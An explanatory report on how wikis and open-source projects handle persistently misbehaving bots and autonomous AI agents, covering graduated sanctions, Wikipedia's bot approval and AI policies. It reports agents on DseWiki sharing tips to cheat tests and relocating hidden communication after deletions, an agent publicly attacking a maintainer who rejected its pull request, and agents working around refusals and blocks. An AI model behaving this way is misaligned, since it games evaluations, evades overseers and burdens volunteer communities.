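# How online communities respond to AI agents and bots that keep misbehaving

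## Shared platforms, autonomous agents and graduated sanctions

A person who types insults into a Wikipedia article usually gets a message asking them to stop, and nothing further happens if they do. In June 2026 the moderators of DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, began deleting pages that AI agents had filled with messages to one another. One of the agents then posted a backup page where the others could continue, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

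Wikis, code repositories and similar platforms let strangers change shared work. Their moderators, meaning anyone with the power to enforce the rules, respond to bad changes in steps, which begin with a message and can end in exclusion. Volunteers developed these steps for people and later extended them to bots, which are programs that edit or post automatically and usually do one fixed task. Autonomous agents are a newer kind of contributor. They are AI systems, built on language models, that choose and carry out their own actions on a platform without a person approving each one. Every bot or agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. The AI company that develops the underlying model may also be the operator, as OpenAI was on DseWiki, or it may know nothing about what a customer has set the model to do.

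### How a wiki and a code project work

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. On most Wikipedia articles a reader presses "edit", alters the text and saves it, and the new version is public at once. The software keeps every earlier version in the page's history, with the time of each change and the account behind it. Anyone who objects to a change can revert it, which means making a further edit that undoes it and restores the previous version. Each article has a talk page where editors argue about its content. Each account has a talk page too, and complaints about conduct go there. If talk does not settle a question, editors can open a request for comment, Wikipedia's formal open discussion of a disputed point or a proposed rule. Administrators are volunteers with extra powers, among them the power to block, a technical measure that stops an account or network address from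 editing. Wikis also set aside test pages for trial edits. (Editors call these sandboxes, a word that AI companies use for the isolated environment in which they run an agent.)

An open-source project keeps its source code in a public repository, often on the hosting site GitHub. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public report that others can discuss. Someone who wants to change the code edits a copy and proposes the change in a pull request. Maintainers, who are the project's moderators, must review the request and can merge the change into the shared code, ask for corrections, or close the request.

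Wikis publish edits before checking them, so a bad edit misleads readers until somebody reverts it. Code projects review contributions first, so a bad pull request seldom reaches users, but a maintainer has to read it to find out that it is bad. On both kinds of platform, the scarce resource is volunteers' time. Manita and Amari (2026) compare the AI policies of six open-source organisations in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* and conclude that AI has made contributions easier to produce but has not made trustworthy human review any easier.

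### Four modes of contribution

The term "AI contribution" covers very different arrangements, which Manita and Amari separate into four modes. They think the most common source of error in policy is treating these arrangements as the same.

In an AI-assisted contribution, a person uses AI as an aid and stays responsible for the result. For example, a Wikipedia editor might translate a paragraph with a model and then check the translation against the original. English Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 in March 2026 to ban AI from generating or rewriting articles, but the site still allows AI translation and basic copy-editing under human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

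In an AI-generated contribution, a model produces the substance and a person reviews and submits it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for an article about their village and post the answer under their own account. The term refers only to where the text came from, not whether the AI acted by itself.

A semi-autonomous agent does a task with many steps, but a person controls the last one. A programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a bug, let it edit several files and run the tests, then read the pull request before submitting it.

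An autonomous agent opens issues and pull requests or posts comments without a person meaningfully approving each action. The main open-source example is an agent called crabby-rathbun. On 9 February 2026 it opened a pull request at matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and two days later it opened another at SymPy, a library for algebra. No person had vouched for the scope, quality or licensing of either pull request. Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the first under the project's standing ban on autonomous agents, and the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name.

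Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". A person who approves forty pull requests an hour without reading them is nominally running a semi-autonomous agent, but in practice the agent is autonomous. The platform cannot easily tell, because in all four modes it sees only an account and a proposed change. But a warning to the account reaches a person in three of the modes, and may reach nobody when the agent acts alone.

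### Graduated sanctions

Communities used mild penalties at first and raised them for repeated or more serious offences long before the internet. The best-known account of this practice is *Governing the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990). Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries, and looked for what the lasting ones had in common. Graduated sanctions are the fifth of the eight "design principles" she identified. Users who break a rule are likely to be penalised by other users, or by officials accountable to those users, according to the seriousness and context of the offence. Penalties range from insignificant fines to banishment.

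A federation of nine irrigation societies in the Philippines shows the range of sanctions in use. Its members rebuild a river dam by hand, sometimes three or four times a year. In 1980 each working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour, and absentees paid a fine. The by-laws of such societies usually also allowed for suspension, expulsion and even confiscation of an offender's land. Attendance was about 94%, and only one of the nine societies had serious trouble collecting its fines.

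Small first penalties look like a mistake on the standard economic account of crime. If breaking a rule brings a gain *B*, and the chance of getting caught is *p*, then a fine *F* deters a calculating offender only when *p* × *F* is greater than *B*. If a farmer has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught stealing water worth 50, only a fine above 500 would deter him. Yet in many of the lasting systems the first fine was far too low to deter anyone on this calculation. Ostrom found this puzzling, and in a later chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) she explained it by treating the first sanction mainly as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, so others who cheat will probably get caught too, and that the neighbours still trust him and want only a token in return.

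This works because most people in these systems follow the rules as long as others do. Ostrom calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, a term she borrowed from a study of taxpayers. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year may only cause resentment. Someone who breaks the rules repeatedly is a much more serious threat, because others begin to feel like fools for complying, so penalties increase for repeat offenders.

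In the chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom reported that a graduate student had coded 33 later papers that tested the design principles. Twenty-four were moderately or highly supportive and one was strongly negative. This is decent support for the eight principles as a group, but it does not isolate graduated sanctions, and the papers dealt with forests, pastures, fisheries and water.

Ostrom's principles don't fully carry over to websites. The first is a clear boundary around who may use the resource, which an open wiki deliberately lacks. Mild penalties also depended on people knowing each other. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, inspectors who saw neighbours cutting forbidden trees in the common forest kept quiet because they knew the neighbours were desperate, and they expected the trouble to pass. A Wikipedia administrator looking at an account created that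 morning has only a list of edits to judge it by.

### The usual order on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's version of graduated sanctions has five main steps.

| Step | Who takes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Talk-page notice | Any editor | Explains the problem and points to the rule |
| Warnings, levels 1 to 4 | Any editor, or an anti-vandalism bot | Harden in tone; level 3 is the first to mention a block |
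| Temporary block | An administrator | Stops editing, typically for a day to a few days, longer for persistent offences |
| Indefinite block | An administrator | Stops editing until an administrator lifts it |
| Community ban | Editors, by consensus | Withdraws permission to edit, in whole or in part |

Editors choose a warning level based on what they believe about the recipient's intent. They assume a good-faith mistake at level 1, make no assumption at level 2, and assume bad faith at level 3. Level 4 is the last warning before a block. Editors may skip the early levels when the bad faith is obvious.

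A ban is a decision about what a user is permitted to do. Administrators may enforce it with a block, which is a setting in the software. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, the Arbitration Committee (a panel that rules on disputes), the Wikimedia Foundation (the non-profit that hosts the site) and, in certain topic areas, administrators can also impose bans. "Indefinite" means only that a block has no expiry date. Most blocked users can still write on their own talk page, where they can appeal.

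Wikipedia's blocking policy forbids blocks meant to punish, retaliate or disparage. Administrators block to prevent damage, deter ongoing disruption and encourage better editing, and they generally don't block over incidents that are no longer current. They may lift a block early if the user agrees to stop and seems to have learned from the episode. Since a revert can repair the page, the remaining concern is preventing further damage, and a volunteer project gains more from helping an editor improve than from punishing them. Wikipedia's *Sanctions against editors should not be punitive*, an essay for administrators, adds that short blocks can come across as slaps on the wrist that annoy people without teaching them anything. It recommends talking first and suggests that restrictions on a topic or a few pages sometimes help more than an indefinite block.

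Prevention in this sense works in two ways. A block stops anything that can't get around it, and it also sends a message, which works only if the recipient can take it in. The steps before the first block only send a message, so they have no effect on a recipient that can't take it in.

The policy is already stricter with bots than with people. Bots need the community's approval before they edit, and administrators may block an unapproved or malfunctioning bot without warning, usually indefinitely. An autonomous agent editing without approval seems to fall under this rule, but an administrator can apply it only after recognising the account as automated. Until then, the agent is treated with the patience that the policy prescribes for newcomers.

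### What the order assumes about the offender

The early sanctions are messages, so they work only if the contributor reads them. A person who logs in to Wikipedia sees an alert when somebody has written on their talk page. An agent that edits through a programming interface may never load that page, and its task may give it no reason to. It may also read the warning and disregard it. AI developers try to make models cautious about instructions found on web pages, because attackers plant them there, and a moderator's request to stop is also an instruction on a web page.

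Numbered warning levels make sense only if the recipient remembers the earlier warnings. An agent may start each session with no memory of the last, unless its operator has given it somewhere to keep notes. An operator may also run hundreds of copies at once. The copy that received the level 1 warning could finish its task and never edit again, while the others continue without having seen it.

A penalty must also take away something the offender wants to keep. An established editor can lose an account with years of work behind it and the good opinion of colleagues. The irrigators Ostrom studied could lose their reputation and eventually their land. An agent may be using a ten-minute-old account for a task that ends the same afternoon, so a block takes very little from it if it can open another account. Its operator might care a good deal about the block or might never hear of it.

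Moderators need to recognize when a new account belongs to a previous offender, and for any sanction beyond a block, they also need to know who is responsible for the account. An agent may change accounts and network addresses freely, and its accounts may not be traceable to its operator. Knowing who is responsible is especially important to open-source projects. Manita and Amari point out that these projects' contributor agreements and review customs all depend on a legally accountable person who can vouch for where the code came from and answer a reviewer's questions. After the crabby-rathbun pull request, someone wrote on SymPy's mailing list that the project's AI policy relied on there being a responsible human behind the tool, and that with an agent nobody would be held accountable.

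Finally, the order depends on offenders working at about the speed of moderators. If a moderator needs ten minutes to notice and answer each offence, giving all four warnings before asking for a block takes 40 minutes. In that time, a person who makes a bad edit every five minutes makes 8, while an agent that makes one every second makes 2,400.

TomWikiAssist, an agent that an administrator blocked in March 2026 for editing without approval, has made part of this argument itself. Its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026) describes how talk pages, appeals and conduct reports presuppose someone who can be reasoned with, has standing and persists across sessions.

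None of these assumptions holds for every human either. Vandals ignore messages, open second accounts and hide behind proxy servers, and Wikipedia's blocking policy covers all of this. But a single contributor may now break all five assumptions together, with little effort. An operator can also build an agent that does better than most people, checking its talk page before every edit, keeping an exact record of past warnings and always replying civilly. How well an agent fits the order depends heavily on how its operator has set it up.

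### Four causes of persistence

Misbehaviour is persistent when a contributor keeps breaking a platform's rules after someone entitled to object has done so, whether by a notice, a revert, a refusal or a block. Volume alone doesn't make it persistent, so a bot that makes ten thousand bad edits before anyone complains meets the definition only if it makes another after a clear warning. Persistent misbehaviour by automated contributors can have four causes.

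The simplest case is a malfunction. For example, a bot might misread a page format and reinsert the same error each time an editor removes it. Nobody wants this, least of all the operator, and blocking the bot limits the damage until the operator fixes it.

Sometimes the bot works as intended, but its operator ignores the rules. The operator knows that a bot needs approval, or learns this from the first complaint, and keeps it running anyway. The operator may believe that the edits are good. Warnings can work in this case if they reach the operator, who can choose to stop the bot.

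An agent may also keep pursuing its task after a refusal, even though its operator never told it to break a rule. It treats the deletion or the closed pull request as an obstacle to get around. The agents on DseWiki appear to be an example, since they were sharing tips on how to cheat in tests that OpenAI had set them, and deletion interfered with that. Traditional bots seldom posed this problem, because a program with one fixed task does not try other ways to complete it.

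The last cause is deliberate abuse, where the operator uses the agent to cause harm through spam, propaganda or vandalism. Explaining the rules to such an operator achieves nothing, so the community can only put up barriers.

A moderator often cannot tell from the edits alone which of these causes is responsible. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports that nobody had sought approval for the edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all of which were on test pages. The missing approval is equally consistent with an operator who skipped the process and an agent that strayed onto the site without the operator noticing. Contacting the operator often helps identify the cause, because an operator who was unaware of the edits will usually turn the agent off, while one who is deliberately abusing the site will come back under another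 name.

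## Setting rules for bots and agents in advance

Wikipedia's order of sanctions begins with a notice that cites a rule, so editors must have agreed on the rule beforehand. Moderators can sometimes act without one; the maintainers of a code project, for example, may reject any pull request they don't want. But without a written rule they have to argue each case from the beginning, and a banned contributor can fairly reply that nobody had forbidden the conduct. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, developers of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, debated how to connect rules to penalties. One wanted to lock the pull request of anyone who uploads "slop" (careless AI-generated work) and responds to a warning with more.

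Some communities require approval before a program may act. Others let people use AI on certain conditions, such as disclosing it and being able to explain the result. Still others prohibit AI contributions, regardless of quality. English Wikipedia's editors use all three approaches. They approve bots one task at a time, set conditions for AI translation, and prohibit AI-written articles.

### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

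As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy is stricter for bots than for people because bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption. With a few exceptions, an operator needs approval for each task before the bot makes any edit.

The operator first files a request on a public page. The request must describe precisely what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will assist it. It should also link to discussions where other editors agreed they wanted the task done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience in that kind of work, so someone with an agent but no editing history would not meet this standard.

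Other editors then comment and ask questions. The policy encourages operators to announce the request where affected editors are likely to see it, because agreements among a few people on a page with little traffic have often caused controversy once the wider community noticed them.

The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with technical skills whom the community has approved, makes the decision. A member usually authorises a short trial first. During the trial, the operator has to supervise the bot, check its edits and repair its mistakes, and the bot has to run slowly enough for others to review what it does. If problems appear, the group may extend the trial until editors are confident that the bot works. Simple tasks from trusted operators can skip the trial, and the group can quickly reject the kinds of request it commonly declines.

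After approval, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can change an account's rights) gives the bot's account a flag, which lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. The account must be separate from the operator's own. Its name should show that it is automated, and its user page must identify the operator. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval.

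The operator's duties last as long as the bot runs, and include answering questions promptly and civilly and repairing any damage. Operators should answer messages about the bot themselves, not through the bot's account. A completely new task usually needs a new request. The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one gives them no right to run anybody over.

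The approval process gives moderators much of the information that later sanctions depend on. They know that the account is automated, who runs it, how fast it should work and what it should be doing. Running a bot without approval is itself an offence, so an administrator can block the account without proving that its edits were bad.

Autonomous agents fit the process poorly because it depends on the operator stating the task precisely. A bot that updates a template does the same thing on the ten-thousandth page as it did in the trial. A good trial is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave, because the agent may act differently on later pages, the operator may change its instructions, or the AI company may update the model.

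The policy also rules out most of the work people would want an agent to do. Unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, including corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, because nobody can foresee every case where a correction would be wrong. An operator can get an exception by showing that there will be no errors, for example with a complete list of the planned changes. The community can also agree to let a task run unsupervised, as it has for bots that revert vandalism at an error rate editors have accepted.

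Creating pages in large numbers also needs approval, whether or not a person assists. The policy does not define "large-scale", although nobody opposed a suggested threshold of "anything more than 25 or 50". In a 2022 request for comment, editors considered defining article creation at scale using rate, source and similarity as criteria. They rejected the proposal almost unanimously, according to the closing statement on *Article creation at scale* from Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee (2022).

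Operators may run small bot tests without approval if the edits are very few, infrequent and confined to test pages. Almost all the edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents were on test pages, but the exemption would cover those only if they were also very few, infrequent and part of testing a bot.

### English Wikipedia's guideline of March 2026

The bot policy regulates automated editing, so it doesn't cover a person who copies an article out of a chatbot and saves it by hand. English Wikipedia had some rules for manual use of AI before 2026. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, an account of 2025 by the training organisation Wiki Education, mentions prohibitions on AI-generated images and on using generative AI in talk-page discussions. In October 2025, editors also adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger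 rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles and that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

Editors replaced it with the broader ban on 20 March 2026 by a vote of 40 to 2, which Maiberg also reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. According to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, the reason for the ban is that the models' output often violates the site's core content policies. Under the two exceptions, editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own, and they may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

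Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had agents in mind as well as people. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a scale no human editor could match, even with a language model. TomWikiAssist had been writing articles only weeks before. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the spirit of the guideline but thought it was too lax.

Administrators could already block an unapproved agent on sight, so the guideline gives them little new power over accounts they have recognised as automated. It mainly adds a rule about the text, which applies regardless of who or what saved it. An editor can remove a generated paragraph without working out whether the account belongs to a person, a bot or an agent. An operator can't defend an agent's article by showing that it is accurate, because the guideline prohibits accurate generated text too. The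 Bot Approvals Group approves only tasks for which there is consensus, and there is now a recorded consensus against any request to let an agent write articles.

Enforcement is harder, because moderators have to establish that a model wrote the text. The guideline warns that some people write like language models, so style alone isn't enough evidence for sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text complies with the content policies and reviewing the editor's other recent edits. That protects innocent editors, but proving a violation can take about as long as checking the article for errors.

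The site's older rule on talk pages prohibits using generative AI in discussions. An agent that answers a complaint in its own words breaks this rule, even if the answer is polite, so only its operator can properly reply.

### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects usually set conditions on AI. The largest survey is by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub for AI rules in dedicated AI policies, contributor guidelines and configuration files for coding agents. They found 245 repositories with a policy, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand. When two of them independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

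Of the 281 policies, 234 permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 42 forbid it. Fifteen forbid it for every kind of contribution. The permissive policies usually come with conditions. Across all 281, 189 require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Another common rule, found in 137 policies, is that contributors must disclose their use of AI, and 122 policies make the human contributor accountable for the result. Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. Seventy-eight policies forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, and only 39 permit it.

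Some policies single out autonomous agents. The maintainers of Zed, a code editor, write that "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents". The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, allow "absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw", the platform that crabby-rathbun ran on. The maintainers of DSPy, a library for programming language models, address agents directly: "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs." They want the agent to have its user submit the work instead.

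Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents remain largely forbidden, but they found relatively few explicit bans. Of the 188 countermeasures against slop they found in the policies, 91 were closing pull requests, 39 were banning or blocking users, and 26 were refusing autonomous agents. Even if each of those 26 comes from a different policy, fewer than one policy in ten explicitly refuses autonomous agents. The 189 policies that require close human involvement support the conclusion better, since an agent acting alone can't satisfy them.

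Other researchers have looked at why projects choose the rules they do. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 prominent projects and communities, 37 of which they found by screening the 800 most-starred repositories and 30 by following links from there. They sorted the projects by how maintainers understood the problem:

- Forty projects admit AI contributions within set boundaries, such as disclosure and a human who answers for the work.
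- Fourteen see some AI contributions as too risky to review at all. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that code from a language model is "tainted" and requires prior written approval before anyone adds it.
- Thirteen apply their ordinary quality standards whatever the tool. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, hold contributors to the same duties on licensing and quality with or without AI.

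These groups overlap. Of the 40 projects that allow AI within limits, 43% also ban some uses outright, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model.

How restrictive open source appears depends heavily on which projects are sampled. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, combined 118 policies from an earlier, smaller survey by Hora and Robbes with a volunteer's list of 106 projects, leaving 209 after removing duplicates. In the first set, 69% of projects allowed AI, while in the second, 36% prohibited it. The volunteer's list was built around the debate over AI, so it probably attracted projects with strong views. The survey of popular repositories is a better guide to how common each rule is, at least among popular projects. Robles and German's work is more useful for understanding the reasons behind the rules. They used a language model for a first pass through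 the policies, then checked every case by hand.

### Six policies compared

Manita and Amari examined fewer policies in more depth. They scored six organisations from 0 to 5 on each of six dimensions. A 0 means the policy doesn't address the dimension. A 3 means it has a mandatory rule that doesn't distinguish agents from people using AI, a 4 means it has a mandatory rule that explicitly covers agents, and a 5 means that rule also comes with a way to verify or enforce it.

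| Organisation | Disclosure | Responsibility | Human oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Reviewers' workload | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| matplotlib | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

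The totals need careful reading because they combine scores for different things. Apache and the Linux Foundation are umbrella bodies whose guidance deals mostly with copyright and licences. They score low because they leave out human oversight, so their totals don't show that they handle licensing badly. The two researchers scored the policies themselves, and they want independent coders to repeat the scoring before anyone treats the scale as stable.

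Matplotlib and SymPy make the most telling comparison because the same agent approached both. Matplotlib bans agents and warns that maintainers may ban users or report them to GitHub. SymPy's policy, then only weeks old, covered only people using AI tools. SymPy contributors still flagged and rejected the agent's pull request, but they had no rule that fitted the case. Manita, who co-wrote the study, proposed an amendment on 13 February 2026. The pull request containing it was closed without merging in March, and the issue Manita had opened about the gap was still open in May.

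No organisation scores above 2 for protecting reviewers' time. Three of the six policies mention the burden on reviewers, but none limits it with measures such as a cap on submissions, a waiting period or automatic sorting. A contributor who follows every rule can therefore still submit more than the reviewers can read. Some projects outside the six have begun to set limits. Yang and colleagues cite Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, whose maintainers limit how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. Such caps are rare, making up only 3 of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues counted.

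### Libera.Chat and agents that can wander

Libera.Chat, a network of text chat rooms popular with open-source projects, assumes in its policy that a bot running on a language model may at any moment take any action its software allows, however its prompt is worded (*Monthly General Meeting, May 2026*, 2026). Bots on the network may not join channels on their own initiative, and staff assume that a model will do so if its software lets it. Staff may therefore shut out agents that would break the rules after a trivial configuration mistake. A permitted bot's administrator, or another person who has agreed to the job, must be present in every channel the bot joins.

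Operators kept connecting agents built with OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes. Several wrote emails suggesting they thought the policy did not apply to their software, according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Attendees considered naming the offending programs but decided against it, because they believed that agents and their operators tend to check a list of examples, not find themselves on it, and conclude that they are exempt. They reaffirmed that software that could in theory "wander" should be banned. They agreed to publish a clearer explanation first and put off any change to the policy until January 2027.

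A rule of this kind lets staff act solely on what the software can do, without waiting for damage or guessing at intentions. But it also excludes an agent that has never misbehaved, because of something it might do. Wikipedia's process at least lets the operator of a harmless bot show that it is harmless, though a trial can't show much about software that may behave differently later.

### The argument over bans

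Supporters of bans argue first that nobody is accountable for an agent's work. Many projects require contributors to sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. An agent has no legal standing to make that statement. Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's sample that prohibit AI, 15 cite this problem and 24 cite uncertainty about copyright more generally.

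One reply is that the operator can sign. Maintainers of CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, hold the human contributor solely responsible and never accept "the AI generated it" as an answer. If a named operator reads the work and answers questions about it, the objection is much weaker, and the agent is no longer acting autonomously in the relevant sense. But an operator may sign without reading the code, so LLVM's policy requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review.

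The other main argument concerns reviewers' time. Projects with prohibitions cite the burden on maintainers more often than any other reason, with 34 of the 42 mentioning it. Before AI, writing a plausible patch took effort, which limited the number of submissions and showed that the contributor was serious. The proposal for LLVM's policy, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, calls low-quality contributions that the sender hasn't reviewed "extractive" because they draw comments and mentoring from the community without comparable effort in return. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes a similar informal social contract, under which editors put enough work into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them.

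Robles and German treat each review as an investment with an uncertain return. In a simplified version, a review takes *c* hours, a share *q* of submissions is worth merging, and each good one saves the project *v* hours. A review may also help a newcomer grow into a regular contributor, which has an expected value of *f* hours. Reviewing is worthwhile when *q* × *v* + *f* is greater than *c*. Suppose a review takes one hour, a good patch saves five, and 15% of patches are good. The patches alone save an average of 0.75 hours per review, less than the hour spent. If the chance of gaining a regular contributor is worth another half hour, reviewing a human newcomer's patch is worthwhile. An autonomous agent is unlikely to become a maintainer, so *f* is close to zero and reviewing the same patch from an agent isn't worthwhile.

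The Zig programming language project bans AI completely. Its maintainers see reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a person, and argue that time spent on AI-generated work doesn't produce new contributors they can trust.

The value of *q* can fall very low. Curl used to pay people for reporting security flaws, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the programme on the HackerOne platform in February 2026. By then, reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none were proving genuine, compared with more than 15% in the past, according to Manita and Amari. But *q* can also rise. In the example above, reviewing an agent's patches is worthwhile once more than one in five is good. The argument from poor quality therefore weakens as agents improve, though even good patches can take more time to review than maintainers have.

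Opponents of bans argue that projects lose useful work, because AI can help people understand unfamiliar code, write more clearly and prepare changes that they couldn't have managed alone. This is a strong argument against banning all AI, and most maintainers seem to agree, judging by the 83% of policies that permit it. It is a weaker argument against banning autonomous agents, because the operator can still read an agent's patch and submit it personally, so the project loses only the work that nobody was willing to read first. The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced their broader ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

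A project could instead judge every contribution on its merits, as curl and others do. This avoids disputes about which tool someone used and lets the project accept good work from any source. However, someone has to spend scarce review time reading each contribution, whereas a ban lets a maintainer close an agent's pull request unread.

Strict rules can also drive away people. Robles and German warn that aggressive filtering protects maintainers but discourages the newcomers who might have replaced them. Five projects in their sample exempt trusted contributors from AI restrictions. This keeps experienced people productive but puts the whole burden of the rule on outsiders. Six others reserve easy tasks for newcomers to learn on.

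The objection about honesty is harder to answer, because under a ban maintainers refuse work from contributors who admit to using AI but may review work from those who conceal it. Even a rule that only requires disclosure can encourage concealment if contributors expect reviewers to treat labelled work worse. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, try to reverse the incentive by promising no penalty for AI use and rejecting pull requests when they suspect the contributor has hidden it. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often contributors comply with disclosure rules, so nobody can yet say whether such promises work.

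A ban that covers only autonomous agents leaves people free to be open about their tools, but it gives an agent's operator a strong reason to hide the agent. Wikipedia's bot process encourages disclosure, because an operator who comes forward can gain a flagged account, higher speed limits and protection from being blocked on sight. The operator of an agent that writes articles can't get any of these, because the community has already decided against that task.

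## Recognising an agent and identifying its operator

When an operator skips Wikipedia's approval process, moderators have to find out whether the account is automated and who is responsible for it. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the other. The agents on DseWiki wrote openly about getting past their restrictions, so a reader could guess that they were programs, but the posts alone did not prove whose programs they were. Conversely, when someone pastes chatbot text into articles under their real name, moderators know whom to ask but can't see whether that person read the text before saving it.

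Whether an account is automated affects whether an administrator may block it without warning and how likely a warning is to reach anybody. Identifying the operator matters because the operator can stop every copy of the agent, including copies that moderators haven't found.

An administrator can block an account for bad edits alone, without knowing whether it is an agent or who operates it. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, quotes an editor who saw no meaningful difference between dealing with an agent and dealing with a human pretending to be one. The editor is right if the aim is to stop a single account.

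### Self-disclosure

An account's own statement is usually the best evidence of automation, because few people gain anything by claiming to be a program. On 6 March 2026, volunteers who check new articles flagged TomWikiAssist's writing as AI-generated. They had evidence only about the text until the agent added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account.

Even so, some editors wondered whether a person was playing a joke on them. Gizmodo reported that the operator later said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. An accurate label on an account therefore doesn't show which posts the agent decided to write on its own.

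An account's self-description is weaker evidence of who operates it. Some of the DseWiki accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Anyone could have registered those names, including someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI. The names became persuasive only because other evidence also pointed to OpenAI. An agent may also give a false name for its operator, because the operator supplied it or the model made it up.

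A lack of disclosure is not evidence that a person is editing. Moderators who rely on disclosure will mostly find the agents whose operators are easiest to deal with.

### Network addresses and client names

Every request to a website comes from a network address, which belongs to an internet provider, a company or a cloud service. Most requests also carry a client name, a line of text that identifies the browser or program, but the sender can put anything in it. An address is harder to fake, because the website's reply has to travel back to it.

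The DseWiki researchers had both kinds of evidence. They suspected that agents had made about 17,000 edits on the wiki, and 98.5% of those edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. Few people edit a wiki from a data centre, so these addresses are good evidence of automation, although some people connect through privacy services that use them. They are poor evidence of who was responsible, because Azure rents computers to many customers.

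The researchers narrowed this down using related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service OpenAI uses to fetch web pages, and visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Traffic from an AI company's fetching service doesn't by itself prove that the company is the operator, because a customer's request can also trigger a fetch. In this case, the account names, addresses and traffic were all consistent with OpenAI being the operator, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

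Network evidence can also lead moderators to the wrong people. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, a message to the mailing list of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, Baptiste reported that huge numbers of home internet connections, most of them in Brazil, were overloading the project's wiki. The client names looked legitimate but included systems as old as Windows 98, and Baptiste thought they were very likely invented. Baptiste also suspected that the owners of these connections were taking payment to relay traffic for AI companies, though the message offers little proof. The programs were only reading the wiki, but an edit relayed in the same way would also appear to come from a home. If moderators block that address, they may shut out a household that knows nothing about the agent.

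On Wikipedia, only checkusers, a small group of trusted volunteers, can look up the IP addresses behind a registered account. They use the addresses to link accounts that seem unrelated, and in 2015 they helped uncover at least 381 accounts involved in an extortion scheme. The addresses of people editing without an account used to be public. *News and notes* (2025), in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, announced that from 4 November 2025 English Wikipedia would show them only to administrators and holders of a new user right. The change protects people who forget to log in, but the volunteer who first notices a strange edit usually has to ask someone else to check where it came from.

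### Timing and volume

Speed used to be an easy way to spot a bot. Nobody can make 20 careful edits a minute for an hour, and an operator with ten thousand identical corrections to make has little reason to run a bot at a person's pace. But agents are useful for different work, and one that writes two articles a day may be doing exactly what its operator wants. Its contribution history will look like a keen volunteer's.

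Wikipedia editors were already discussing this problem when TomWikiAssist appeared. In a thread that began in mid-February 2026, some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covered agents regardless of their technology. Others replied that an agent could easily edit at a human pace and still cause concern. Both points hold, because a rule can cover agents without helping editors find them. TomWikiAssist had edited at a human pace, and patrollers identified it from its prose.

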